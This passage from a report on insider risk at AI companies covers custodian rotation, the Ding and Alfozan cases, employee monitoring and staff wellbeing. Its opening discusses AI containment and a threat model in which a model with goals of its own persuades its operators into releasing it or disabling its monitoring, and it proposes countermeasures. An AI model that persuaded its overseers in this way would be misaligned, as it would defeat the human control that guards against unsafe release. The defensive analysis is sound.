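Later writers mostly looked for technical solutions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. They treated its human operators as a weak point and focused mostly on ways to restrict the system. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, gives advice on building software to confine an AI during testing and includes manipulation of staff among the attacks to guard against. Neither paper tested whether some operators are harder to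 persuade than others, or whether rotating them helps.

Since then, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in text conversations about British policy that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with goals of its own could use this ability on the people who audit it, though they did not test that.

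Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slower and less visible influence on 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

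This may seem to count against rotation. The usual reason for rotating operators is that long exposure wears people down, but in this experiment it did almost nothing. The stronger influence took a single sitting, so limiting terms to three years, or even three weeks, would not prevent it. Rotation could even help a persuasive model by giving it more chances to succeed. If each new operator had a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one did would be 46% with 12 operators and 84% with 36.

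But the experiment covered eight weeks and one policy that came up occasionally. An operator may work closely with the same model every day for years and may come to like it, as Lemoine evidently did. None of the persuasion studies measured attachment. Participants also risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a custodian who disables a safeguard risks prison. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. The 5% in the example above is invented, and the true figure for a trained custodian could be much lower.

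Time away may weaken a model's influence on a custodian, but slowly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in experiments with voters, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If that fading were steady, roughly 60% to 70% would remain after a two-week absence. The custodian would also have to stay away from the model, which is difficult at a company where everybody uses it to write code.

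Other measures address persuasion more directly than rotation. The people who talk to an unreleased model should not be the ones who can release it or switch off its monitoring, so that the model would have to persuade someone it never talks to. The company can also limit the length and speed of the model's replies to operators. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the length and speed of human messages, its persuasive effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, no better than that of debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who has never worked with the model could also read a sample of the conversations and look for operators who have started to argue on its behalf, which would provide a successor's fresh view without giving another person access.

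### A rotation scheme for custodians

No study has established how long a custodian's term should be. Three years is a reasonable start for people who hold keys or grant access, because it spreads the cost of training and leaves time to become good at the job. Italy's customs agency sets shorter terms for riskier posts, and an AI company could do the same if its records showed problems increasing in the third year. With six posts and staggered three-year terms, one custodian would leave every six months, so the team would not lose all its experience at once.

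The successor should overlap with the outgoing custodian for perhaps six weeks, but does not need the keys during that time. They can practise on dummy files while the outgoing custodian still does the real work. A custodian with something to hide would use the handover to explain away every oddity, so the successor should go through the accounts, exceptions and logs alone and write down what looks strange before hearing any explanations.

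On the day of transfer, the company should give the successor access and remove the predecessor's. It should not keep the old account open in case of questions, because the predecessor can answer them by phone. People who steal from an employer often do it just before they leave, so the company should also look closely at the predecessor's last month of activity.

If the key to a model's weights is split so that any two of three custodians can rebuild it, two former custodians who kept their shares could still do so after all three have been replaced. Giving their successors new shares of the same key does not solve this. The company has to encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy every copy that the old key can open.

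Each custodian should also take one long absence a year, following the Federal Reserve's model. If it counts as ordinary paid leave, the only extra cost is the stand-in's time to review the work. But a custodian who knows the dates months ahead can hide signs of misconduct first, so the company should also use unannounced stand-ins. For example, it could pick one working day a month at random for each custodian and swap their shift with a colleague's that morning. This would disrupt a scheme that needs attention every day within a month, and would have about an even chance of disrupting one that needs attention one day a week within three months. ACFE found that organisations with surprise audits typically caught frauds after eight months, compared with 16 months for those without, although the cautions about its other figures apply here too.

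Finally, a former custodian could return after a year or more in another job, with fresh vetting. This makes short terms much easier to staff. Over six years, six posts with one-year terms need 36 people if nobody returns, but only 12 if people alternate between a year in the post and a year out of it. Returning custodians already know the work, and a year away gives colleagues time to find anything they left behind.

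Staff will accept rotation only if leaving the post isn't a demotion. Some European border agencies have used transfers to punish petty corruption, and if an AI company did the same, every routine move would look like an accusation. The company should state in the original offer the end date, the next job's grade and pay, and the right to apply for the post again, so that nobody has reason to wonder later why a particular person is leaving.

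## Noticing a change in a trusted employee and responding

Rotation and enforced absence give a company a fresh look at someone's work on set dates, but an employee can get into trouble at any time. Of more than 200 convicted American spies, all but one appear to have entered government service with no intention of betraying it, according to *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022). Some later said they had treated the five years between security reviews as a chance to misbehave. A company therefore needs a way to notice when a trusted employee has changed, and to respond without making matters worse.

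### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, set out the best-known account of how a loyal employee becomes a danger. Their critical-path model has four elements, which tend to come in this order:

1. Predispositions are what a person brings to the job, such as an illness that affects judgement, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
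2. Stressors are events that put pressure on the person, such as a bereavement, a debt or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviours are things that colleagues or managers can see, such as arguments, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. A problematic response by the organisation means that it ignores the behaviour, investigates it badly or reacts so harshly that it provokes the person.

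Risk grows as these accumulate, but a good response or a change in circumstances can take someone off the path at any stage. Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. A supervisor had recommended discharging her, and the Army had received psychological advice not to deploy her. After a demotion and a violent episode, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to classified systems. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it moved an angry custodian to another team but forgot to remove their access to the model weights.

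Shaw has since added stressors that affect a whole organisation, such as mergers and changes of leadership. AI companies have had plenty of these. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Such events may raise the risk, but they affect all staff at once, so they don't help a security team identify which employees pose a greater risk than others.

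### How well the model predicts

The model fits past cases well. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In 80% of cases, the insider had already come to the organisation's attention for concerning behaviour. A separate study of 24 convicted US spies found that 20 had problems with alcohol.

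These figures describe only people who did harm. Most employees have a quarrel or a disappointing review at some point, so the 92% is hard to interpret without the same figure for loyal colleagues. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to harm their employer, and that the field has not shown it can predict who will.

Later work uses the model to score people. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security* describes one version that takes an analyst about two hours per person and another that takes 20 minutes. In a pilot study by the model's developers, people with no known problems scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27.0, and known insiders scored 51.7.

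The insiders' average score was much higher, but averages don't show how many harmless people scored just as high. Investigators also look more closely at the lives of people they have caught, which gives a scorer more to count. The developers, who earn money by training people to use the model, agree that nobody has fully validated it. A proper test would score a large group of employees and then wait several years to see who did harm.

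The model can also miss people. Its developers name Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, as someone who gave little away. But almost anything can look like a warning after an arrest. Shaw and Sellers, for example, had earlier listed Montes among people who showed concerning behaviour because she had walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting.

Some of the predispositions would be unfair to use, and possibly illegal. Shaw and Sellers include travel to or emigration from places associated with an adversary. That criterion would count against a large share of AI researchers and could amount to discrimination by national origin.

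Given the base-rate arithmetic for screening tests, no score of this kind can justify removing somebody. The model is more useful for identifying when help might work and for reminding employers that their own response is one of the causes.

### Where warnings come from

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury later convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, describes the kind of logs a large technology company keeps. Google recorded file transfers to outside storage services such as Dropbox. It also compared employees' login locations with their badge scans, so that a badge scan in California and a login from abroad would raise an alert. Such contradictions are among the most useful warnings, because they have few innocent explanations and don't require judging anyone's personality.

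Logs don't capture every way of taking information out. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied US Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017. According to Lang, 73% of the insiders used no technology to get the material out. The usual method was to hide it in a bag or clothing, and 11 people memorised it. Many of those cases date from a time when paper records were common, and nobody can memorise model weights. But a researcher can memorise a training method, so logs protect research know-how less well than they protect weights.

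Colleagues can notice things that no log records. Lang finds that in most insider incidents, especially deliberate ones, somebody knew of worrying behaviour beforehand and either kept quiet or reported it to people who mishandled it. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial firms, which found that in 31% of cases other people, most often coworkers, had specific information about the insider's plans.

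Lang lists several reasons why staff don't report concerns about a colleague, including loyalty, fear of retaliation and reluctance to get someone fired. A company can make reporting easier by asking staff to report particular events, such as a request to borrow a badge, instead of asking whom they distrust. Reports of events are also less likely to turn into reports about whoever is shy, foreign or unpopular. The company should tell the person who made a report what happened next, as far as privacy allows. Security staff should screen out complaints that are really about a disclosure to a regulator, which whistleblower law may protect.

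Self-reports cover what the employer cannot see, such as a recruiter's offer or a dinner with a foreign official. A spy won't make them, but if the rule is clear and everyone else follows it, failing to report is a breach that the company can prove without proving espionage. Staff will report more if the company replies within a day or two, usually with "fine, thanks for telling us".

Personnel records show who has lost a promotion, filed a grievance or resigned. These are ordinary events, and the security team does not need a feed of them. It is better for the personnel department to answer specific questions when a concern already exists. The department can also notify security automatically about resignations, because those change a person's access.

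### Software that reads and watches

Companies increasingly use AI to search for warning signs. Software can learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it, such as its first 3 a.m. download. Other products analyse what staff write. Shaw describes one that measures disgruntlement by how much more anger, blame and sense of victimisation a person expresses than their peers. It also looks for signs of suicide risk, substance abuse and religious extremism, and describes the writer's personality.

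Using software to score the tone of staff messages goes well beyond what most employers should do. Angry messages are common at a company where people argue about whether its products are safe. Staff who know about the scoring will complain somewhere else, so managers will hear less about problems they could fix. Lang warns that developers have built many such tools without enough input from social scientists, and that the tools can be fast and powerful but also biased and ineffective.

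Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidance, the ban covers software that judges mood from someone's face, voice or typing rhythm, but not software that analyses only their words. The guidance also limits the safety exception to protecting life and health, not property, so a company could not rely on it to watch custodians' faces for signs of theft.

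A tool that scores disgruntlement from text may therefore fall outside the ban, but it must still comply with European data protection law, which requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. The AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings further duties, including human oversight. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff. The United States has no comparable general ban, though New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring.

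Ordinary logs show which files an employee opened, and an AI assistant's logs also show what the employee wanted to know. A company could flag questions unrelated to someone's job, but assistants' logs also contain half-formed ideas and personal worries. The company could reasonably search for a few narrow patterns, such as questions about where model weights are stored or when executives meet, and require approval from outside the security team before anyone reads the rest.

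### Weighing warnings together

The alert threshold should depend on how many cases the analysts can handle. Suppose a company monitors 500 people in privileged roles for 250 working days a year, or 125,000 person-days. If the software flags one person-day in 1,000, analysts get 125 alerts a year, two or three a week, and can look into each one properly. If it flags one in 100, they get five every working day and will soon start closing them unread.

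Most alerts have a simple explanation, such as a deadline or a new laptop. The rest should go to a small team from security, legal, personnel and clinical staff. Security knows what the employee did and what they could do next. The personnel specialist knows about any recent grievance or planned move. The lawyer decides what the company may look at and makes sure it preserves evidence. The clinician, often an outside psychologist, advises on how the employee might react and whether they may need help, but shouldn't share anything learned in treatment.

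The team should first discuss the case without naming the employee, which makes it harder to judge the person by reputation. Suppose an engineer has downloaded 40 gigabytes at night, has recently missed a promotion and has stopped coming to lunch. The last two facts are sad but common. The download matters, and the team can check it against the engineer's current project in an hour. If the project explains the download, the team should close the case and delete the notes about promotion and lunch, because someone will otherwise bring them up in the next case. If nothing explains the download, the company has a security problem whether or not the engineer is unhappy.

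The team also needs somebody who can decide the same day, a written reason for each decision, and a deadline for moving each open case forward or closing it. Otherwise people may remain under suspicion for months without knowing it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Most dates in the timeline come from the indictment. The badge-scan dates come from Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Information about the December download comes from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which describes the trial evidence.

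| Date | What happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts copying text from Google files into a notes application, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account | Missed: the method hid where the text came from |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offers him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month | Missed: he does not report it |
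| October 2022 to March 2023 | He spends five months in China and joins investor meetings for Rongshu | Missed |
| May 2023 | He has uploaded more than 500 files and now runs his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan | Missed: he does not report this either |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Missed for five weeks |
| 2 December | He uploads more files, to a second personal account | Caught by Google's monitoring |
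| 4, 6 and 8 December | A colleague scans his badge at his US office while he is in China | Missed for three weeks |
| 8 December | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | Missed: the earlier uploads stay undiscovered |
| Mid to late December | He downloads the stolen trade secrets to his own computer | Missed |
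| 26 December | He resigns by email | Google leaves his laptop working for three more days |
| About 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, locks the laptop, searches his network history and checks its camera footage | Caught |

Google's monitoring worked on 2 December, but the company failed to respond adequately. Investigators had reason to search Ding's network history by 8 December at the latest, but they accepted his signed assurance and did not search until three weeks later, when they found a year of uploads. After giving that assurance, Ding downloaded the secrets, less than two weeks before resigning, and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI carried out a search the day before he was due to leave.

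On 8 December the company's badge records placed Ding at his office while he was in China answering an investigator's questions, presumably remotely. Asking where he was and checking the camera at the door would have exposed the deception that day. The colleague who scanned the badge, an intern according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, said Ding had asked them to do it. An intern may not know that scanning someone else's badge is a security matter, or may not feel able to refuse an engineer.

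In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing.

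A judge found a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google but not enough evidence of spying for a state. Companies can usually establish what an employee copied, but they may never learn for whom, so their rules should let them cut off access before they find out.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. The allegations below come from the Department of Justice and CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Further details come from Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, which draws on the criminal complaint, and Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times.

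| Date | What prosecutors or reporters say happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Alfozan exchanges messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tries to recruit him | Invisible to an employer unless he reports it |
| 17 August to 16 September 2026 | He asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners meet | Apparently missed, though the tool kept a record |
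| September | The Saudi communications minister attends a round table that Alfozan hosts in San Francisco | Visible to anyone there |
| September | Cameras record him near the executive conference room on eight occasions | Apparently missed at the time |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build and hide a recorder | Invisible to an employer: a private account |
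| About 28 September | Someone plugs a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in the room | Missed for two days |
| 30 September | Staff find the recorder during a routine check and then install a camera | Caught |
| 5 October | The camera shows Alfozan looking behind the television, and security staff find a similar device in his unattended bag | Caught |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him | |

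A routine physical check uncovered the device, and an engineer's odd questions apparently did not lead to its discovery. Before then, few of the warning signs would have seemed important on their own. Many people walk past a conference room, and an engineer who is hosting an event with a minister may ask an assistant about the minister's visit. Together, the signs might have justified a conversation about outside contacts.

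The check may also have come late. Prosecutors say Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings and captured dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, the recording began well before 28 September, and OpenAI either overlooked an earlier device or did not check the room. Sweeping the most sensitive rooms weekly, at unpredictable times, would limit such a leak to days.

AI helped mainly after the discovery. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. Its AI tool may also have helped the alleged scheme by answering questions about executives' movements.

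The case for espionage has weakened, while the evidence of recording has grown. In October a judge refused bail after prosecutors pointed to a one-way ticket to Riyadh and a WhatsApp message from the royal telling Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan answered "100", a common sign of agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The defence replied that he had an interview for US citizenship in November.

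On 24 November the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at the hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices and found trade-secret material on his computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) notes that prosecutors also objected to any assumption that their investigation was complete. The defence calls him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

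According to Combs, Alfozan's lawyer complained that his client's birthplace had attracted the most attention, although it "is not evidence of anything". The alleged bugging would be just as worrying wherever the engineer was born.

### Teaching staff to recognise an approach

Both men allegedly received approaches from abroad. Staff can learn to recognise and report such approaches, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for training on this. But AI companies publish little about their training, so outsiders cannot judge it.

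According to the indictment, Google trained staff to protect its intellectual property when they joined and periodically afterwards, and often gave more training to those on sensitive projects. Ding also signed an agreement to keep Google's information confidential. None of this stopped him, and training was never likely to stop someone who had decided to break the rules.

Training is more likely to work on the people around an insider, and on employees who don't yet realize they are being recruited. Recruiters from a foreign intelligence service seldom identify themselves. Lang notes that hostile individuals and states use LinkedIn and Facebook to find, entice and trap people with useful knowledge. A recruiter might pay an AI researcher to give a talk, then to write a harmless report, and only months later ask for something confidential. By then the researcher has accepted money and may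 be afraid to tell anyone.

A useful course would work through such a sequence and show at each stage what to report and to whom. It would also explain that someone who reports late is still better off than someone who never reports. A few concrete examples would help interns and office staff more than a lecture on geopolitics. The course could teach them, for instance, never to scan another person's badge and to tell security if anyone asks them to. A company could measure the result by sending staff fake approaches and counting how many they report. It should warn staff that it does this, and use the numbers to improve the course, not to discipline anyone.

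### From a first conversation to a decision

When the concern is vague, the first step should be a conversation. A manager who has noticed mistakes or a short temper can ask how the person is. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him by treating him abruptly and angrily. His account is self-serving, but a manager loses nothing by keeping the conversation calm.

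The order changes when there is specific evidence of theft. The company should then copy the logs, suspend access and only after that ask questions. Google questioned Ding while he still had his laptop and his access, so he learned that the company was watching. OpenAI took a different risk by leaving a camera in the room and waiting. Waiting produced evidence and made sense because only one room was bugged and executives could avoid it, but it would be reckless if the suspect could copy a model's weights.

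A company can adjust someone's duties as a step between talking to them and suspending them. A custodian whose parent is dying might come off the night rota and stop approving transfers for a month. This works best if anybody can ask for it. If it happens only to people under suspicion, colleagues will see it as an accusation, and custodians will hide their troubles.

In a suspension without prejudice, the company removes an employee's access while it looks into a concern, without implying guilt. Pay, bonuses and share vesting continue. The employee gets a written notice with the general reason, a contact and a deadline for reviewing the suspension, perhaps ten working days later. One security officer should be able to suspend access immediately, just as one engineer can stop a model, but restoring it should take two people. The company can use the same procedure as for enforced absence,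 so that colleagues see only that the person is away.

Even short suspensions are a burden. Ten a year, at ten working days each, add up to 100 lost days of work, and a single absence already strains the rota in a team of 12 custodians. This gives managers a motive to delay suspending someone, so they shouldn't make that decision.

The investigator should come from outside the employee's reporting line and should write down the allegation at the start, because an open-ended search through years of messages will turn up something embarrassing about nearly anyone. The investigator also has to look for innocent explanations, interview the employee and let them bring a colleague or lawyer. If the evidence points to a crime, the company should call the police or the FBI early, because an amateur interview can spoil a prosecution or prompt the suspect to run.

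Someone other than the investigator then decides the outcome. On the first day of Ding's trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyer told the jury that a person can be a bad employee without committing a crime. An employer has to decide whether the person broke a rule and, separately, whether they can still hold a privileged role. A researcher who copied files home to work at the weekend might keep their job but lose their privileged access for a year. A custodian who did nothing wrong but is too ill for the work might move to another role with no disciplinary record.

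The company should give the employee its reasons in writing, leaving out details that would expose a colleague who reported the employee. The employee should also have time to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. Unlike the nuclear programme, the company should consider any recovery since the decision, because an employee who has finished treatment or paid off a debt has removed the reason for the concern.

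Employees whom the company clears should return to the same job, not a quieter one. The company can restore their access in stages over a week or two while they catch up. It should correct their files, tell everyone who knew about the suspension how it ended, and check a month later that they aren't being shut out. It should also tell its staff how many suspensions end with the employee returning. If nearly all end in dismissal, staff won't believe that suspension implies no guilt, and they will be slower to report a worry about a colleague.

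### When somebody leaves

Departing employees are a risk because they have less to lose and may want to take their work with them, often in their last month. Dismissed employees may also commit sabotage. According to Shaw and Sellers, they carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical computer systems in one study. The study covered only detected sabotage, and most people who lose a job don't sabotage anything, but precautions take little effort.

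When a custodian gives notice, their access to weights and keys should end within an hour, and everyone should know this in advance so that nobody takes it as an insult. The company keeps paying them until their last day, and they hand over their work by talking to their successor. A dismissed employee's access should end during the dismissal meeting, which should be private, short and polite, with money and practical help already arranged.

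Closing one account is not enough. The company has to work through the inventory of everything the person could reach:

- passwords, security keys and badges, including any that open a contractor's building
- access tokens, scheduled jobs and AI agents that run under the person's name
- shared and emergency credentials, which need replacing because the person may remember them
- shares of a split encryption key, which call for re-encrypting the weights
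- company files on personal phones, laptops and cloud accounts

Someone else should then try to log in as the person and confirm that every attempt fails. Staff at cloud providers and other partners also need to know that the person no longer speaks for the company.

The final review of a departing employee's activity should reach back much further than the last month. For Ding, a search of the 30 days before his resignation would have found the upload of 2 December but none of the more than 500 files he had copied by May. For the few people who had access to weights or keys, the company can search the whole period of their access, at least for large transfers and uploads to outside accounts.

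Former custodians also remain useful to a foreign intelligence service, because they know how the protections work and who now operates them. A company cannot monitor them, but it can give them a phone number to call if somebody approaches them. They are more likely to use it if they left on good terms.

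## Protecting the wellbeing and independence of the staff

If people can lose their jobs for admitting distress, many will hide it. The company may then have an unwell custodian who still has access to the system and is afraid to ask for help. Something similar happened at Germanwings, where private doctors had declared the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz unfit for work, but neither he nor they told the airline. French investigators concluded that he probably feared losing the right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance to replace his income if he did.

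### Pilots who avoid doctors

Pilots are the best-studied group, because a medical examiner can ground them. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), published by ALPA, a pilots' union, describes a survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and six other physicians. The survey found that 56.1% had at some time avoided health care, mostly for fear of losing the medical certificate they need to fly. Minoretti's *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (2025) reports that 26.8% had withheld or misstated something on a health questionnaire for the same reason, and 45.7% had sought informal care, such as talking privately with a doctor they knew.

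Surveys of other pilots show a similar pattern, though the questions differed too much for a close comparison. The military figures below come from *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* and the French ones from *Mental health of airline pilots in France*.

| Group | Pilots | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| US pilots of all kinds | 3,765 | 56% had avoided health care |
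| US military pilots, from the same survey | 264 | 72% had avoided health care, and 34% had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor |
| Canadian pilots | 1,405 | 46% had avoided or delayed care for a symptom |
| French airline pilots | 1,220 | 28% would not tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms |

The North American percentages may be too high. Practical Neurology's *airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* reports that Hoffman found his respondents through advertisements on social media and through Air Force clinics. Pilots who resent the medical rules have more reason to answer such an advertisement. A single skipped appointment in a long career may also count as avoidance. The US sample included private and corporate pilots, so its results are not specific to airline crews. Underreporting could also push the percentages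 down, because some people who hide an illness from their examiner will not admit it in a survey either.

In the French survey, 54% of pilots said they would report psychological symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their career. An employer cannot honestly promise that, since some illnesses make it unsafe for a person to hold the keys. But an AI company could promise that a custodian who steps back will keep their grade and pay, that a clinician will advise on how long the break should last, and that the post will be open to them afterwards.

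The earlier example of 500 privileged employees, 25 of whom have a problem that seriously affects their judgement, illustrates the value of such a promise. If the company removes anyone who admits to a problem, ten people might come forward while the other 15 keep quiet and continue working with full access and no help. If it offered paid breaks instead, only five might keep quiet, which would cut the number working while impaired by two-thirds. These figures are invented, but a strict rule can easily leave more impaired people in place than a lenient one.

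### Security clearances

People with US security clearances have similar fears, although the government seldom takes a clearance away because of illness. Lang reports that only five in every 100,000 people lose or fail to get a clearance solely because of a psychological issue. Among four million clearance holders, that would be about 200 people. The figure leaves out cases where illness was one reason among several, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

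The government has tried to reassure staff. An online course from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells them that seeking help does not endanger a clearance and that security officers see it as a sign of good judgement. It adds that investigators who learn that someone has visited the agency's counselling service will not ask for further details. Since a 2016 revision, the clearance form has asked mainly about court orders, hospital stays and a short list of serious diagnoses, instead of counselling in general.

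It is hard to tell whether any of this has made people less afraid, because the low rate of refusals reflects how officials decide cases rather than what applicants believe. Lang also cites two industry surveys in which more than 70% of employers thought they supported their staff's mental health adequately, while 27% of employees agreed. An AI company should therefore publish how its cases end, as far as small numbers allow, rather than rely on a reassuring policy.

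### Peer support

European airlines have had to offer pilots a support programme since 2021. In the peer support schemes Minoretti describes, trained volunteer pilots listen in confidence, give practical advice and refer colleagues to clinicians when necessary. Written rules set out when a volunteer must alert someone else. The volunteers know what night flights and medical renewals are like, and they have no say over anyone's licence.

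That separation seems to matter a great deal. Researchers interviewed 21 US airline pilots in December 2023 for *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*. Minoretti reports that all of them hesitated to disclose psychological symptoms and 81% were unwilling to use services provided by their employer or the regulator. The US military has tried to build trust in its official doctors instead. Many flight surgeons wear flight suits and fly regularly, partly so that pilots will confide in them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lie to Fly’ Is Part of Pilot Culture*. The 72% of military pilots who had avoided care suggest this has not been enough.

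There is little proof that peer support makes flying safer. Minoretti calls it one of the most promising measures, but the review grouped 54 documents by theme and calculated no overall effect. Confidentiality also makes the schemes hard to study, since volunteers cannot hand over a list of the people they helped. The evidence does support keeping the helper separate from the examiner, because pilots consistently say they avoid services linked to their certificate.

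An AI company with 12 custodians would struggle to copy the airline model, because the custodians share a rota and any volunteer among them would also approve the others' requests. Former custodians would be a better choice, since they know the work and no longer have access. Several companies could also share a pool of volunteers and an outside clinic. A foreign recruiter would value knowing which custodian is in trouble, so the volunteers would need some vetting and should keep no written record of names. They should explain at the start of the first conversation what they cannot keep secret, such as a plan to hurt somebody or to steal the weights.

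### Strain in the missile force

US missile launch officers have one of the jobs most like a custodian's. They work 24-hour shifts underground, mostly waiting, and the Air Force expects them to make no mistakes. In 2013 the Associated Press reported on an unpublished RAND study in which thirteen launch officers who volunteered averaged 4.4 on a burnout scale from 1 to 7, where 4 or more indicated burnout. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole force, but courts-martial were also more than twice as common in the missile force as in the Air Force overall in 2011 and 2012.

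In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. It suspended about 90 of them, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Investigators had discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted, so they shared the answers. All of them were certified under the military's personnel reliability programme, which had not detected the cheating.

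After nuclear staff cheated on tests, the Air Force removed nine commanders, made the tests pass or fail, and introduced extra pay for nuclear duty. An AI company could create the same incentive to cheat by ranking approvers on how many fake requests they catch. Custodians would soon warn each other when a test was under way. The company would get better information by reporting results only for the whole team.

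### Workload at AI companies

Evidence about workload at frontier AI companies comes mostly from press reports. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That summer OpenAI gave most employees a week off after many had been working about 80 hours a week, according to Wired. Reporting from 2026 describes the pressure but doesn't give hours. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

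None of this evidence is about custodians specifically, and some researchers choose such hours because they love the work. But tired people make worse guards. Lang cites a 2021 survey by the password company 1Password in which 59% of burned-out employees said they followed their employer's security rules, compared with 80% of other employees. Burned-out employees were also more likely to say they downloaded software without permission (48% against 30%). Heavy workloads could have caused both the burnout and the rule-breaking, and the answers were self-reported to a company that sells security products.

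Custodians' hours are easy to limit because they work to a rota. Six custodians could keep two people on duty around the clock by working 56 hours a week each, and a company short of vetted staff would be tempted to let them. Hiring enough people for a 40-hour week costs more and slightly increases the number of people with access, but an approver at the end of a 56-hour week is more likely to approve a request without reading it.

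### Good treatment and close monitoring

Grievances, like fatigue, give employers a security reason to treat staff well. CPNI's study found that many insiders were disaffected and that managers had often left their grievances unresolved. Lang explains the link through the "psychological contract", the unwritten deal in which an employee offers effort and loyalty in return for fair treatment. When employees think the employer has broken the deal, most work less hard or leave, but a few take revenge.

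In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied three things that might make staff want to act in their employer's interest: engagement with the job, close ties with colleagues, and perceived organisational support, meaning a belief that the employer values people's work and cares about their wellbeing. They surveyed about two dozen organisations that belonged to a group for sharing information on insider threats. Organisations that rated higher on support reported fewer incidents of insider misbehaviour, and this link was clearer than the links for engagement or ties with colleagues.

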